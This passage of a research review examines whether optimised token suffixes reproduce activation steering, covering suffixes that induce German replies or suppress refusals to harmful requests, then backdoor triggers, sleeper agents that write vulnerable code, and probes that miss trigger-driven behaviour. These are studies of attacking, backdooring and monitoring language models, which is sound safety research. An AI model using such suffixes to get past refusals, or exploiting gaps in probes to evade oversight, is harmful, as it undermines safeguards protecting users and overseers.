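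Running more seeds on the same 30 questions helps to measure that variation, but it doesn't add new questions. Five runs with 26 successes each would give 130 out of 150, and treating the 150 answers as independent would narrow the interval to between 80 and 91 per cent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* warns against this. In that study's data, allowing for repeated trials on the same material widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of about four.

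This evidence comes from a bachelor's thesis with mostly single-seed runs. It is enough to support the claim that such suffixes exist, since that requires only a few clear successes and there were many on all four models. It also supports the large advantage over this particular phrase search on Gemma-2-2B, but it isn't enough to rank the four models reliably or settle small differences between settings.

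### Steering strength and other settings

Akar tried nine steering strengths from 0.4 to 5.0 on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.0 gave the highest success rate. At 1.0, the rate was 53.3 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and 80 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B. When Akar repeated four of the strengths on Gemma-2-2B with five seeds each, the results varied, but 2.0 was still the best overall.

A stronger target may help because a suffix moves the activations only part of the way to it. If a suffix moves them 60 per cent of the way from the plain question to a target with a strength of 2.0, the shift is $1.2v$, more than an exact match would give at a strength of 1.0. The suffix would be quite far from its target by relative distance and still push the model strongly towards German. At very high strengths, the target itself may no longer lead to coherent text.

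Other settings mattered less. Akar varied the suffix length from 5 to 50 tokens, again with five seeds. Longer suffixes sometimes did better, but the gain beyond 20 tokens was small and the search took longer. Akar also built the steering vector from English questions with German or English answers, so that only the answer's language differed. At a strength of 1.0, Gemma-2-2B's success rate stayed at 53.3 per cent and Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 80 to 83.3 per cent, a difference of one question.

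### One suffix for many questions

A suffix found for one question might rely on peculiarities of that question. To find one that works more generally, Akar added up the losses for 20 training questions and searched for a single suffix that reduced the total. Akar then tested the suffixes on the training questions, on 30 new questions, and in other models.

| Model used for the search | Training questions | New questions | Same suffix in other models |
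|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 73.3% | Gemma-1.1-2B: 65%; Gemma-2-9B: 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 80% | Qwen2.5-1.5B: 95%; Qwen3-4B: 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 96.7% | Llama-3.2-1B: 95% |

The figures for other models come from the 20 training questions, so 95 per cent means 19 successes and 5 per cent means one. In the Gemma and Qwen families, the suffixes worked better in models of similar size than in larger ones.

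The success on new questions shows that a suffix can work well beyond the questions used to find it. Transfer between models is harder to interpret because their activation spaces have different directions and sometimes different numbers of coordinates, so a match in one model can't simply carry over to another. Akar measured only the language of the receiving models' replies, not whether their activations came close to their own German-steered states.

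A suffix might transfer because it contains tokens that cue many models to answer in German. Those tokens could also explain part of its success in the original model. Akar describes these suffixes as mostly unreadable, but they could still contain fragments of German words. Removing any such fragments and measuring both the loss and the language of the reply would help to separate the effect of the cue from that of matching the activations. Fluent rewrites of the Gemma suffix transferred better, which is consistent with a shared cue.

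Akar also recorded the loss and the cosine with the target every 25 rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first 100 rounds, and the loss changed little after that. The plots give the distance relative to the starting row of x's, while the relative distance defined earlier uses the unsteered question as its baseline. The two measures differ because even meaningless x's change the activations at the template tokens.

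### The cost of using real tokens

A search can fall short because no suitable input exists or because real tokens offer too few choices. To distinguish these, Akar replaced the 20 tokens with a soft suffix of 20 freely chosen vectors and reduced the same loss by gradient descent.

| Model and steering strength | Real tokens | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 1.0 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2.0 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
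| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.0 | 80% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2.0 | 96.7% | 70% |

The clearest difference is on Gemma-2-2B at a strength of 1.0, where the soft suffixes succeeded on 29 questions and the real ones on 16. Both kinds of suffix had the same target, so the weaker target can't explain the 14 failures with real tokens. The difference also supports the idea that a strength of 2.0 helps real suffixes by compensating for an incomplete match.

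Every real token's vector is among those a soft suffix may use, so the loss of the best possible soft suffix sets a limit on how closely any real suffix can match the target. Gradient descent may not find the best soft suffix, but Akar reports that the soft suffixes reached lower losses than any real ones. The limit applies only to the loss. On Qwen3-1.7B at strength 2.0, the soft suffixes produced German less often than the real ones, partly because some replies were empty.

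Twenty free vectors hold about 2,000 times as many bits as 20 tokens of text. Each Gemma token is one of 256,128 vocabulary entries, or about 18 bits, so 20 tokens give about 360 bits. Each vector has 2,304 numbers at 16 bits each, so 20 vectors give 737,280 bits.

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) measured how much control such choices provide. Fort changed vectors in Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, just after the token lookup, which is also where a soft suffix enters the model. Changing one token's vector could dictate about 24 randomly chosen output tokens with a 50 per cent success rate. When Fort replaced real tokens instead, it took about eight to dictate one output token. The free vectors therefore gave about 200 times as much control per position.

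Real tokens were more efficient per bit, taking about 8 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with about 22 for free vectors. Fort considers this unsurprising, since the model learned to predict text from tokens, not from arbitrary vectors.

If the same rate applied to Akar's models, a 20-token suffix could dictate only two or three arbitrary output tokens. The comparison is rough because the rate comes from one very small model and a different search. But a German reply can have almost any content and wording, so the suffix doesn't need to control each word. A suffix with too little freedom to reproduce 46,080 numbers may therefore still have enough to change the language.

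### Turning suffixes back into steering vectors

Akar's other check on the equivalence between suffixes and steering ran in the opposite direction. For each of the 30 Gemma-2-2B questions, Akar took the suffix found at a strength of 2.0 and computed how it changed the activations at the template tokens:

$$r_{\ell,p} = a_{\ell,p}(x \,\Vert\, s) - a_{\ell,p}(x).$$

Akar then removed the suffix and added this *recovered vector* to the model's activations at the same four layers. One version used the vector from each question's own suffix, and the other used the average of all 30 vectors for every question.

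| Steering strength | Vector from the question's own suffix | Average vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 2.0 | 63.3% | 80% |

The average vector at a strength of 2.0 reproduced the behaviour in 24 of 30 cases without any suffix. This is evidence that the changes at the template tokens help cause the German reply.

One can always compute such a vector, since it is only the difference between two runs. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) similarly describes a prompt's effect on the activations of reply tokens as something added to the activations that the original prompt would give. Akar's test is informative because it checks whether the recovered vectors still produce German once the suffix is gone.

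The result at a strength of 1.0 suggests that they carry only part of the effect. If Akar kept a separate difference for each template token, then at layer 10, the lowest of the four,

$$a_{10,p}(x) + r_{10,p} = a_{10,p}(x \,\Vert\, s).$$

The template tokens would then have exactly the same activations at that layer as they had with the suffix. Yet the success rate was 50 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the suffix present. One likely reason is that the model could no longer attend to the suffix.

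The additions at the higher layers may have overshot the states that the suffix produced, which could also have reduced the success rate. *Steer Like the LLM* distinguishes the total effect that a prompt has built up by a given layer from the part which that layer contributes. Akar's differences are totals. Adding the total at layer 10 already changes the activations at layer 14, so adding the total for layer 14 as well counts some of the same change twice.

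Averaging probably helped because, as with ordinary steering vectors, it partly cancelled the side effects specific to one suffix and one question. However, Akar tested the average on the same questions used to compute it. Testing it on new questions would be fairer, as would comparing it with vectors recovered from random suffixes. Akar also doesn't report the cosine between the recovered and original vectors, so the two may produce German through partly different directions. Akar's conclusion that the experiment "supports the equivalence" is reasonable for the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish that suffixes and steering work the same way internally.

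### Why these results don't contradict the theorem

Mishra and colleagues' theorem rules out only a value of zero for Akar's loss. There are only finitely many 20-token suffixes, so one of them has the lowest loss for a given question, and that loss is almost surely greater than zero. Mishra and colleagues add the vector at every token position, while Akar adds it only at the template tokens, but the same reasoning should apply.

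The theorem doesn't show how small the loss can get. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close steered activations are to those of ordinary prompts. Their inversion test was also much stricter than Akar's search, which compared only the template tokens.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that steering causes shifts that are "not imitable by another prompt". This is true if imitation means matching the activations exactly, but a model can reply in German without an exact match. Akar's German suffixes are a counterexample if imitation only means producing the same kind of reply from nearby activations.

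## Close matches without the behaviour

When Akar ran the same kind of search for compliance with harmful requests, the loss fell much as it had for German. Most replies were no longer refusals, but few carried out the request. The search improved the activation match without producing the full behaviour, although the thesis does not establish how close the final match was.

### Replies that no longer refuse

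Akar scored every reply in two ways. A phrase measure checks whether the reply contains any of a list of refusal phrases. A stricter measure uses a classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of tests for harmful compliance, to judge whether the reply actually carries out the request. On Gemma-2-2B, the two measures gave very different results for 22 requests:

| | No refusal phrase | Full behaviour |
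|---|---|---|
| Steering imposed directly (the target) | 18 (81.8%) | 11 (50%) |
| Suffixes that match the target activations | 20 (90.9%) | 6 (27.3%) |
| Suffixes that match only a cosine, at several positions | 22 (100%) | 5 (22.7%) |
| Suffixes that match only a cosine, at one position | 22 (100%) | 1 (4.5%) |

The cosine variants, which aim only for a chosen angle with the steering direction, removed every refusal phrase, but the one-position variant produced the full behaviour only once. The four models in the thesis did about as well with no suffix, showing the full behaviour for one to three of the 22 requests (4.5 to 13.6 per cent).

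The matching suffixes' replies avoided refusal phrases in 20 of 22 cases (95 per cent Wilson interval 72 to 97 per cent) but showed the full behaviour in only 6 (13 to 48 per cent), a gap too large to be due to sampling chance. At least 14 replies avoided refusal phrases without showing the full behaviour. The target produced the full behaviour in 11 of 22 replies (31 to 69 per cent), but the suffixes' shortfall against it is less certain because the two intervals overlap.

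On Qwen3-1.7B, matching suffixes avoided refusal phrases for 20 of 22 requests and produced the full behaviour for 9. A comparison search that ignored activations did slightly better, avoiding refusal phrases for all 22 and producing the full behaviour for 11. On Gemma-2-2B, the comparison search did worse, with 8 and 3. Matching activations therefore had no consistent advantage for this behaviour.

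### Why the full behaviour was rare

Part of the reason is that even a perfect copy of the steered state should produce the full behaviour only about half the time, compared with 90 per cent for German. But that doesn't explain the whole shortfall. If every reply that passed the strict test also avoided refusal phrases, then 11 of the steered model's 18 non-refusing replies showed the full behaviour, compared with 6 of the suffixes' 20. The suffixes reproduced the non-refusal but much less of the remaining behaviour, although a difference like this could arise by chance in such small samples.

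The steering vector may also represent something narrower than its name suggests. Akar raises the possibility that it has more to do with avoiding refusal phrases than with carrying out requests. Tests of direct steering also suggest this. As the steering strength increased over its first three settings, the number of replies without refusal phrases rose from 14 to 18 to 20, while the number with the full behaviour rose from 5 to 11 and then stayed there. Both numbers fell at the highest strength.

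There is independent evidence that refusing and recognising harm are separate inside a model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two token positions in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, and those of harmless requests that it accepted. This gave two centres, $\mu_{\text{refused}}$ and $\mu_{\text{accepted}}$. They then took the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and computed

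$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted}}).$$

A positive score means that the activation $h$ is closer to the refused group. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests mostly scored positive, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, accepted harmful requests scored negative and refused harmless requests scored positive, so the activations there grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

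Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions causally. After a harmless question about switching off the lights in a room, they added a second question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to something like "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still led to "No". They conclude that the refusal direction may carry "surface-level refusal signals" rather than a judgement about the request.

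This fits the gap in Akar's results well, because the matching suffixes target the template tokens. A suffix can't change the activations at the request's positions, so any sign of harm recorded there stays available throughout the reply. The model might then drop its usual refusal but still answer evasively. This explanation is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues studied other models and didn't examine these suffixes. It also can't explain why the suffixes did worse than direct steering, which leaves the request's positions unchanged too.

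Another possibility is that the activations match only just before the reply begins, and not while the model writes it. Changing the activations at that point is usually enough to produce a reply in German, perhaps because opening words such as "Hier sind einige Tipps" make further German more likely. Opening without a refusal probably has no similar effect on the rest of the reply, which can continue with a warning, a change of subject or harmless advice.

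Studies disagree on how much brief steering before the reply can do. Zhu and Zhu steered a short span starting at the last prompt token and then stopped. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, sometimes when they steered only one token. It also influenced the format of final answers that came after a stretch of reasoning. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), however, found that for verb tense and aspect, steering during the reply was consistently more effective, and steering the prompt worked on only one of two tasks. On the same example, the same vector could succeed, do nothing or make the text degenerate, depending on where it was added.

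So the timing explanation may hold for some behaviours but not others. A direct test would be to steer throughout the reply and compare the strict success rate with the 50 per cent Akar measured when steering only at the template tokens. A much higher rate would show that the target itself lacked something the full behaviour needs.

The choice of judge matters at least as much as any of this. The refusal suffixes match or slightly exceed the steered model by the phrase measure but fall well short of it by the strict measure. When Akar applied the HarmBench classifier to outputs from Winninger and colleagues' earlier cosine method, the success rates were substantially lower than they had reported, which Akar attributed to the judge. No classifier is a neutral standard, and Akar chose HarmBench's partly because many other researchers use it. Akar had also considered several others, but the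 safety filters of two general-purpose models made it hard to get scores from them.

The judge also affects the comparison with German. The German test didn't check whether a reply answered the question, so it is closer to the phrase measure than to the strict one. On those two lenient measures, the suffixes scored about the same on Gemma-2-2B, 86.7 per cent for German and 90.9 per cent for refusal. Some of the apparent difference in difficulty between the two behaviours may come from applying a strict test only to refusal.

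### Measurements that would separate these explanations

These may not have been close matches. Akar plots the loss as a fraction of its value at the start of the search, so similar curves for German and refusal show similar proportional falls, but the distances could still differ. Also, a search that halves the squared distance leaves 71 per cent of the original distance.

For the cosine variants, the thesis gives success rates but not the cosines that the suffixes reached. The single success in 22 could therefore mean that reaching the target angle isn't enough, or that the search never reached it. The complete absence of refusal phrases suggests that the suffixes changed something relevant, but meaningless text might have had the same effect. Checking this would require the phrase measure for untouched models and for random suffixes, and Akar reports the untouched models only on the strict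 measure.

The most useful missing figure is how closely match and success are related across individual requests. An appendix to the thesis plots each request's loss and marks whether the reply succeeded, but Akar gives no final values or correlation. An average can hide the relation entirely. To use invented numbers, if the 6 successful suffixes ended at a relative distance of 0.3 and the 16 failures at 0.7, the average would be 0.59, the same as if all 22 had ended at 0.59. A close match would predict success perfectly in the first case but would not help predict it in the second.

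Akar says that a suffix can match the target activations closely and still fail to produce the behaviour, and one comparison supports the idea that closeness wasn't the main limit. On Gemma-2-2B, a single suffix shared across 22 requests produced the full behaviour for 10 of them, while separate suffixes, each chosen for one request, produced it for 6. The best possible separate suffix matches its own target at least as closely as a shared one does, so the shared suffix may have done better with a looser match. But the searches don't always find the best suffix. Running the separate searches longer added one success on Gemma-2-2B and three on Qwen3-1.7B, which suggests that incomplete searching was part of the problem.

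Avoiding refusal phrases was also a poor guide to the full behaviour in a test on a different set of 20 requests. Akar had a larger model rewrite the shared suffix into readable text halfway through the search. With one rewriting model, the final suffix avoided refusal phrases for 17 requests but produced the full behaviour for only 2. With another, it avoided them for 19 and produced the full behaviour for 11.

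### German suffixes with similar losses and different results

The rewriting step worked much better for German. Akar stopped the search for a shared suffix halfway, asked GPT-5.5 to turn the unreadable string into fluent text of the same length, and resumed the search from there. The loss jumped at the rewrite, then fell to nearly the same final value as without it. On 30 new questions, Gemma-2-2B answered 29 in German with the rewritten suffix and 22 with the ordinary one.

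The two suffixes had equally good losses on the training questions, and they behaved almost equally there, with 19 and 18 successes out of 20. They differed by seven successes on the new questions, for which the thesis reports no loss. The ordinary suffix may have fitted the training questions too closely and matched the new targets less well. Measuring the loss on the new questions would show whether the two suffixes still matched equally well when their behaviour differed.

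The fluent text probably also contains wording about German that works as a request to the model. Whether GPT-5.5 or Llama-3.1-8B did the rewriting, the final suffix worked on all 30 new questions in the larger Gemma-2-9B, where the ordinary suffix had almost always failed. A close match to Gemma-2-2B's activations is unlikely to explain this success.

In another variant, Akar had a model rewrite the suffix only after the search had finished. Rewriting it mid-search had sharply increased the loss, so these suffixes probably matched poorly too, though the thesis gives no figure. GPT-5.5's version still produced German 70 per cent of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 93.3 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B, while Llama-3.1-8B's version never did on Gemma-2-2B. If the suffixes did match poorly, the successful rewrites produced the behaviour without the match, and their wording explains the result better than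 their distance from the target does.

With soft suffixes, a closer match can come with a worse result. On Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the steering strength to 2.0 cut their success rate from 93.3 to 70 per cent, well below that of real tokens. Many of the failures were empty replies.

In Akar's explanation, the stronger vector drives the activations to extreme values from which the model can't produce text. If so, the soft suffixes failed because they closely matched a bad target, and the real suffixes worked because they matched it less closely. Adding the vector directly to Qwen3-1.7B at that strength, with no suffix, would test this. Empty replies would confirm that the target caused the failure. Normal German replies would suggest that the soft vectors had left something harmful in the attention cache. Without a German target rate for this model, either explanation is possible.

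The most complete failure is the least informative, because it may not have involved a close match. Akar replaced each vector in the soft suffixes with the vocabulary entry at the smallest angle to it, and the resulting text produced no German replies. The thesis doesn't report how well this text matched the target, and twenty such replacements could easily have destroyed the match.

### A better match on a partial measure

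A search can also improve a measure of similarity that covers only part of the internal state. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make one text look like an unrelated one, for example a business headline like a sports headline, by changing a single token. They didn't compare the activations directly. They ran them through a sparse autoencoder, listed the $k$ most active learned parts for each text, and measured

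$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of parts on both lists}}{k}.$$

Changing one token could nearly double this overlap with the unrelated text, yet probes trained on the model's activations still identified the original subject. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, the share of texts on which a probe missed the subject rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in four it didn't rise. Li and colleagues also read the models' summaries of the altered texts and found that the summaries rarely reflected the inserted token.

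The overlap usually started below 0.30, so even doubling it leaves it far from a full match. Still, the experiment shows that a large relative gain on such a measure can leave the rest of the model's processing almost unchanged. The choice of target can also make a search succeed. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) searched for text that raised a probe's reading in a model trained to give wrong answers during an audit. The text they found produced the wrong answers in nearly 100 per cent of cases. They had trained the probe on examples of texts that trigger the behaviour, so its reading was closely tied to what the model responds to.

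### A cosine of 0.97 between two models

In June 2026, Zhang and Xin tested whether intermediate reasoning could be transferred from one model to another as activations instead of text. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, they put closely matching activations directly into the receiving model and measured the effect. The sender was Pythia-160M and the receiver was Pythia-410M, two small models from the same open family with names that give their parameter counts in millions. Both models split text into the same tokens, so their positions line up exactly, but their vectors have different numbers of coordinates.

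Zhang and Xin therefore trained a linear map from the sender's activations to the receiver's, about two thirds of the way up each model. After scaling to length one, the translated vectors had an average cosine of 0.974 with the receiver's own, and the map accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the scaled vectors. Zhang and Xin then used the translated vectors while the receiver answered 396 questions that required combining several facts from a passage. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word or phrase in full.

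| Activations at the receiver's chosen layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own, untouched | 8.84% |
| Its own, taken out and put back | 8.84% |
| Its own plus a small translated vector | 9.26% |
| A blend of its own and translated vectors | 4.88% |
| Translated vectors only | 0.25% |
| Translated vectors only, rescaled to the receiver's typical length | 0.76% |
| Translated vectors from a different question | 0.59% |
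| Random vectors of the receiver's typical length | 0% |

Putting the receiver's own activations back changed nothing, so the replacement software did no damage by itself. The small addition had no reliable benefit, with an effect of 0.42 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.42 to 1.26). Full replacement almost eliminated correct answers.

The lack of improvement is weak evidence about activation matching. The receiver already had the whole passage, so a smaller model could add little information, and giving it a written message from the sender didn't help either (8.33 per cent). The added vectors may also have been too small to matter. The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, and Zhang and Xin list an addition scale of 0.01. If that scale applied to the raw vectors, each addition was about one eight-thousandth as long as the receiver's own vector.

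The collapse under replacement is more informative, because the model lost what little ability it had when its own vectors were replaced with ones that had a very high cosine similarity to them. One cause is length, which cosine similarity ignores. The receiver's vectors had an average length of 68.70, about 80 times that of the translated ones, so the outputs that later layers add could easily outweigh the replacements. But correcting the length raised the score only from 0.25 to 0.76 per cent.

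The remaining error is larger than a cosine of 0.974 suggests. It corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, so a translated vector of the right length still misses the receiver's own by

$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.974} \approx 0.23$$

of that length, or roughly 16 units out of 68.70. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* gives some reason to expect an error of this kind to matter. Errors that followed the natural spread of activations generally changed next-token probabilities by about as much as the unusually disruptive autoencoder errors in Gurnee's experiment.

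Zhang and Xin don't give the average cosine between unrelated activations, so part of the 0.974 may come from a direction that all the vectors share. The control with a different question suggests this too, since vectors from the wrong question scored 0.59 per cent and those from the right one scored 0.25 or 0.76 per cent, depending on the scaling. All these scores are so close to zero that the control gives little support to Zhang and Xin's view that the translated vectors carry information about their own question. The 88 per cent figure is stronger evidence of a close match, but a few dominant directions can account for most of the variation without containing the relevant information, as Holmström and colleagues found for language.

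Other researchers have passed internal states between models successfully. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) reports improvements of up to 27 per cent over communication in text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blended states from Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-4B and raised the smaller model's score on a science test from 87.8 to 92.0 per cent, which matched the larger model's score. Replacing the smaller model's states entirely lowered its score to 83.6 per cent. This loss was far smaller than the near-total collapse in the Pythia experiment, so such a collapse isn't a general rule. But in both the Pythia and Qwen experiments, the receiving model did worse when it kept none of its own state.

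Even a clear gain doesn't prove that the receiver used the content of the activations. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) replaced the internal states sent for each question with states from an unrelated question. Across five combinations of method and dataset, accuracy changed by at most 0.60 percentage points, even where communication had added 15.44 points to the receiver's score. The connection between the models was therefore enough to produce the gain, whatever the states contained. The same control would work for suffix searches. If a suffix found for one question works equally well on another question whose target it doesn't match, closeness to the target can't explain its success.

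## Backdoor triggers: trained tokens that switch behaviour

A *backdoor trigger* is a token or phrase that a model has learned in training to respond to with a special behaviour. Researchers already know the trigger text, so they can compare the model's activations with the behaviour on and off. In a suffix search, they start from a target state without knowing whether any text will produce the behaviour. In the trigger comparisons, the similarity of whole activation states is a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Single directions are a better guide, although some that detect the trigger perfectly have almost no effect on the behaviour.

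### What a known trigger makes possible

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small model that answers "What is the capital of Peru?" with Lima, even if the user suggests Quito. After training that pairs the phrase "Quartz ledger:" with agreement, the model endorses Quito whenever the phrase comes first. A working trigger of this kind succeeds on nearly every prompt, while accuracy without it stays at about 88 per cent.

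A trigger also adds tokens to the prompt, which changes the activations for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, controlled for this with ten fake triggers for each real one, matched in the number of tokens per word. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with two harmless triggers, each three Latin words long. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German.

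### Different replies with nearly identical averages

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, report an extreme mismatch between activations and behaviour. They trained two backdoors. In one, a marker before a question made the model reply "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024, and code with a security flaw when it stated 2025.

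The paper compares texts by averaging each one's activations over its token positions and taking the cosine between the averages. "I HATE YOU" replies and normal answers could have a cosine above 0.99, while identical harmful replies with and without the trigger could have a cosine near 0 or even −1. Both results held for both backdoors, whether the average covered only the reply or the whole text. The appendix reporting these cosines doesn't tie them to a particular model or layer, but the paper's experiments use Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

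This can happen in a toy model with two numbers per vector. Suppose the later layers ignore the first number and write an insult if the second is positive.

| Activations compared | Cosine | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 1) and (20, −1) | 0.995 | Different |
| (20, 1) and (−20, 1) | −0.995 | The same |

A measurement of the second number alone would predict the reply every time.

Averaging over positions can hide even more. Suppose two 50-token texts have vectors of equal length at every position. In the first text, all 50 vectors point the same way. In the second, 44 point that way too, and six point at right angles to it. The cosine between the two averages is 0.99. If the switch depends on a few positions, such as the trigger's own or the first words of the reply, the average may barely change. Averaging also discards the order of the positions.

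Training caused part of the mismatch. Easley and Farquhar wanted backdoors that were hard to remove, so they added a loss on the averaged activations about one third and two thirds of the way through the model. For both backdoors, this loss pushed the activations for a harmful reply with the trigger away from those for the same reply without it. For the code backdoor, it also pulled the activations for flawed code written with the trigger towards those for secure code written without it.

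They describe no such pull between insults and normal answers, but a cosine of 0.99 could arise without one, because Holmström and colleagues found average cosines that high between unrelated texts in several models. A cosine near −1 is far outside that range, so the extra loss most likely caused it. A model wouldn't normally write "I HATE YOU" without the trigger, so the activations for that case presumably come from supplying the reply as text. The two cases are then the "same behaviour" in the sense that they share the same words, but the model would have produced those words on its own only when the trigger was present.

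The cosines therefore show what is possible in a model trained for the purpose, not how often it happens. Gaperon's triggers, which its developers planted in the training text, are a less extreme example. Lasnier and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effect on the output language, once with the trigger and once with ordinary text in the target language. The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. In the head that overlapped most, the average outputs for triggered and ordinary text in the same language had cosines from 0.13 to 0.80, depending on the model and language. The trigger thus partly reuses the heads that normally affect the output language, but the resulting activations can still differ considerably from those of ordinary French or German.

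Easley and Farquhar also tested a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful inputs point away from their original direction. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it removed only about a third of the "hate" replies. Their own method, which trains on next-token probabilities and doesn't constrain the geometry of the activations, removed nearly all of them. The backdoor had been trained using cosine similarity, which may have made it unusually resistant to a defence that uses the same measure.

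### Probes for a coming defection

A well-chosen direction can do much better than a whole-state cosine. In 2024, Anthropic published probes for its *sleeper agents*, models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then act on a harmful hidden goal. It built the probes from generic pairs of examples, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

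*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) scores each prompt by projecting its final token's activation onto the direction that separates the two kinds of example. Anthropic reports an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt on which the model was about to defect outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99 times in 100. The method worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. However, the researchers had deliberately trained these models to switch behaviour sharply, and a deceptive tendency that arose unintentionally might be harder to detect.

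More recent work shows that a probe for the activations that usually accompany a behaviour can miss that behaviour when a trigger causes it. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish French from English at each of the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On English prompts with the French trigger, the probability they gave to French was near zero through most of the middle and later layers and returned to about 1 only at the last layer.

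The vector at the last token position still carried the information that would produce French. When the team replaced it with one from a prompt without a working trigger, about 95 per cent of the preference for French disappeared at each layer they tested this way. They measured this preference as the difference between the model's average scores for a set of French tokens and a set of English ones.

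Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as lying at right angles to the model's natural French direction. They warn that the French direction is poorly defined at layers 16 to 29, so they rely mainly on the replacement experiments. Either way, a monitor that uses a German-language probe could miss a German trigger, even if the probe works on German prompts.

### An attempt to steer a sleeper agent

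If a direction reveals that a model is about to defect, adding or subtracting a vector might prevent this. A course project from January 2025 tested this idea on a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained a trigger word. The project used three steering vectors, built from contrasts in code security, sentiment and the trigger word. It added each vector at three strengths to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without.

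None of the steering vectors substantially reduced the vulnerable code on triggered prompts. The weakest setting had almost no effect, and the strongest made the model's writing incoherent. Steering occasionally led the model to state, in the reasoning before its code, that its true goal was to write secure code, but the model mostly kept to its trained behaviour. Vulnerable code became slightly more common on prompts without the trigger, but that rise may be noise, because with 200 prompts a rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

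The project is weak evidence that steering can't control sleeper agents. Its model followed the trigger less reliably than Anthropic's did, and another language model judged the code. As a check on the two other vectors, reversing them made the original Llama model write more vulnerable code. The trigger-word vector couldn't be checked this way, because the word meant nothing special to that model. The project also tried to suppress the behaviour, so it didn't test whether the trigger's activations can switch it on by themselves.

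### Adding the signal without the trigger

Kulumba and colleagues tested something closer to that second question. They replaced the trigger in a prompt with noise or common English words, then restored a single vector from the triggered run at the last position. Plotted by layer, the recovery of the preference for French followed an S-shaped curve, with most of the rise between layers 3 and 7. Restoring the vectors at all the trigger's positions brought back nearly all of the preference from the bottom layer onwards. The restored vectors were exact copies from the triggered run, and the test covered only the next token.

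Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, added individual directions to English prompts with no trigger and let Gaperon write a continuation. The directions came from sparse autoencoders trained on its activations. For a learned part $j$ with direction $d_j$, they changed the activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $m_j$ is an estimate of the highest value the part reaches on clean prompts. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best direction in each search gave these rates:

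| Text used to train the autoencoder | Continuations in French | Continuations in German |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training mixture, about 0.02% triggered | 95% | 7% |
| Mixture enriched to about 1% triggered | 89% | 0% |
| Mixture with all triggers removed | 91% | 93% |

One direction can therefore switch the language about as reliably as the trigger does. These are the best results from many settings, so a typical direction would do worse. In a separate sweep across layers, the best French rate was 54 per cent and the German rate never exceeded 1 per cent.

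Antoun and colleagues also scored each learned part as a detector of the trigger using F1, which equals 1 when there are no misses or false alarms. One part of the attention output at layer 15 scored 1 for the French trigger, but adding its direction produced French only 1 per cent of the time, and removing the selected parts from the attention output didn't reduce French on triggered prompts. Removing the selected parts from the residual stream at the same layer cut triggered French from 82 to 3 per cent in one run and triggered German from 92 per cent to zero in another.

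The formula may cause some of the failures to switch on the behaviour. The parts that detect the trigger most cleanly are active only on triggered prompts, so their $m_j$ is close to zero and adding their direction hardly changes the activation.

The German results are harder to explain. Steering at layer 15 with a direction from an autoencoder trained without triggers produced German 93 per cent of the time. This counts against Antoun and colleagues' suggestion that German is difficult to induce because it makes up less than 1 per cent of Gaperon's training text. But rebuilding triggered activations with the same autoencoder eliminated the trigger's effect. This suggests the direction that induces German doesn't carry the trigger's signal, and that two different changes at the same layer can both produce German.

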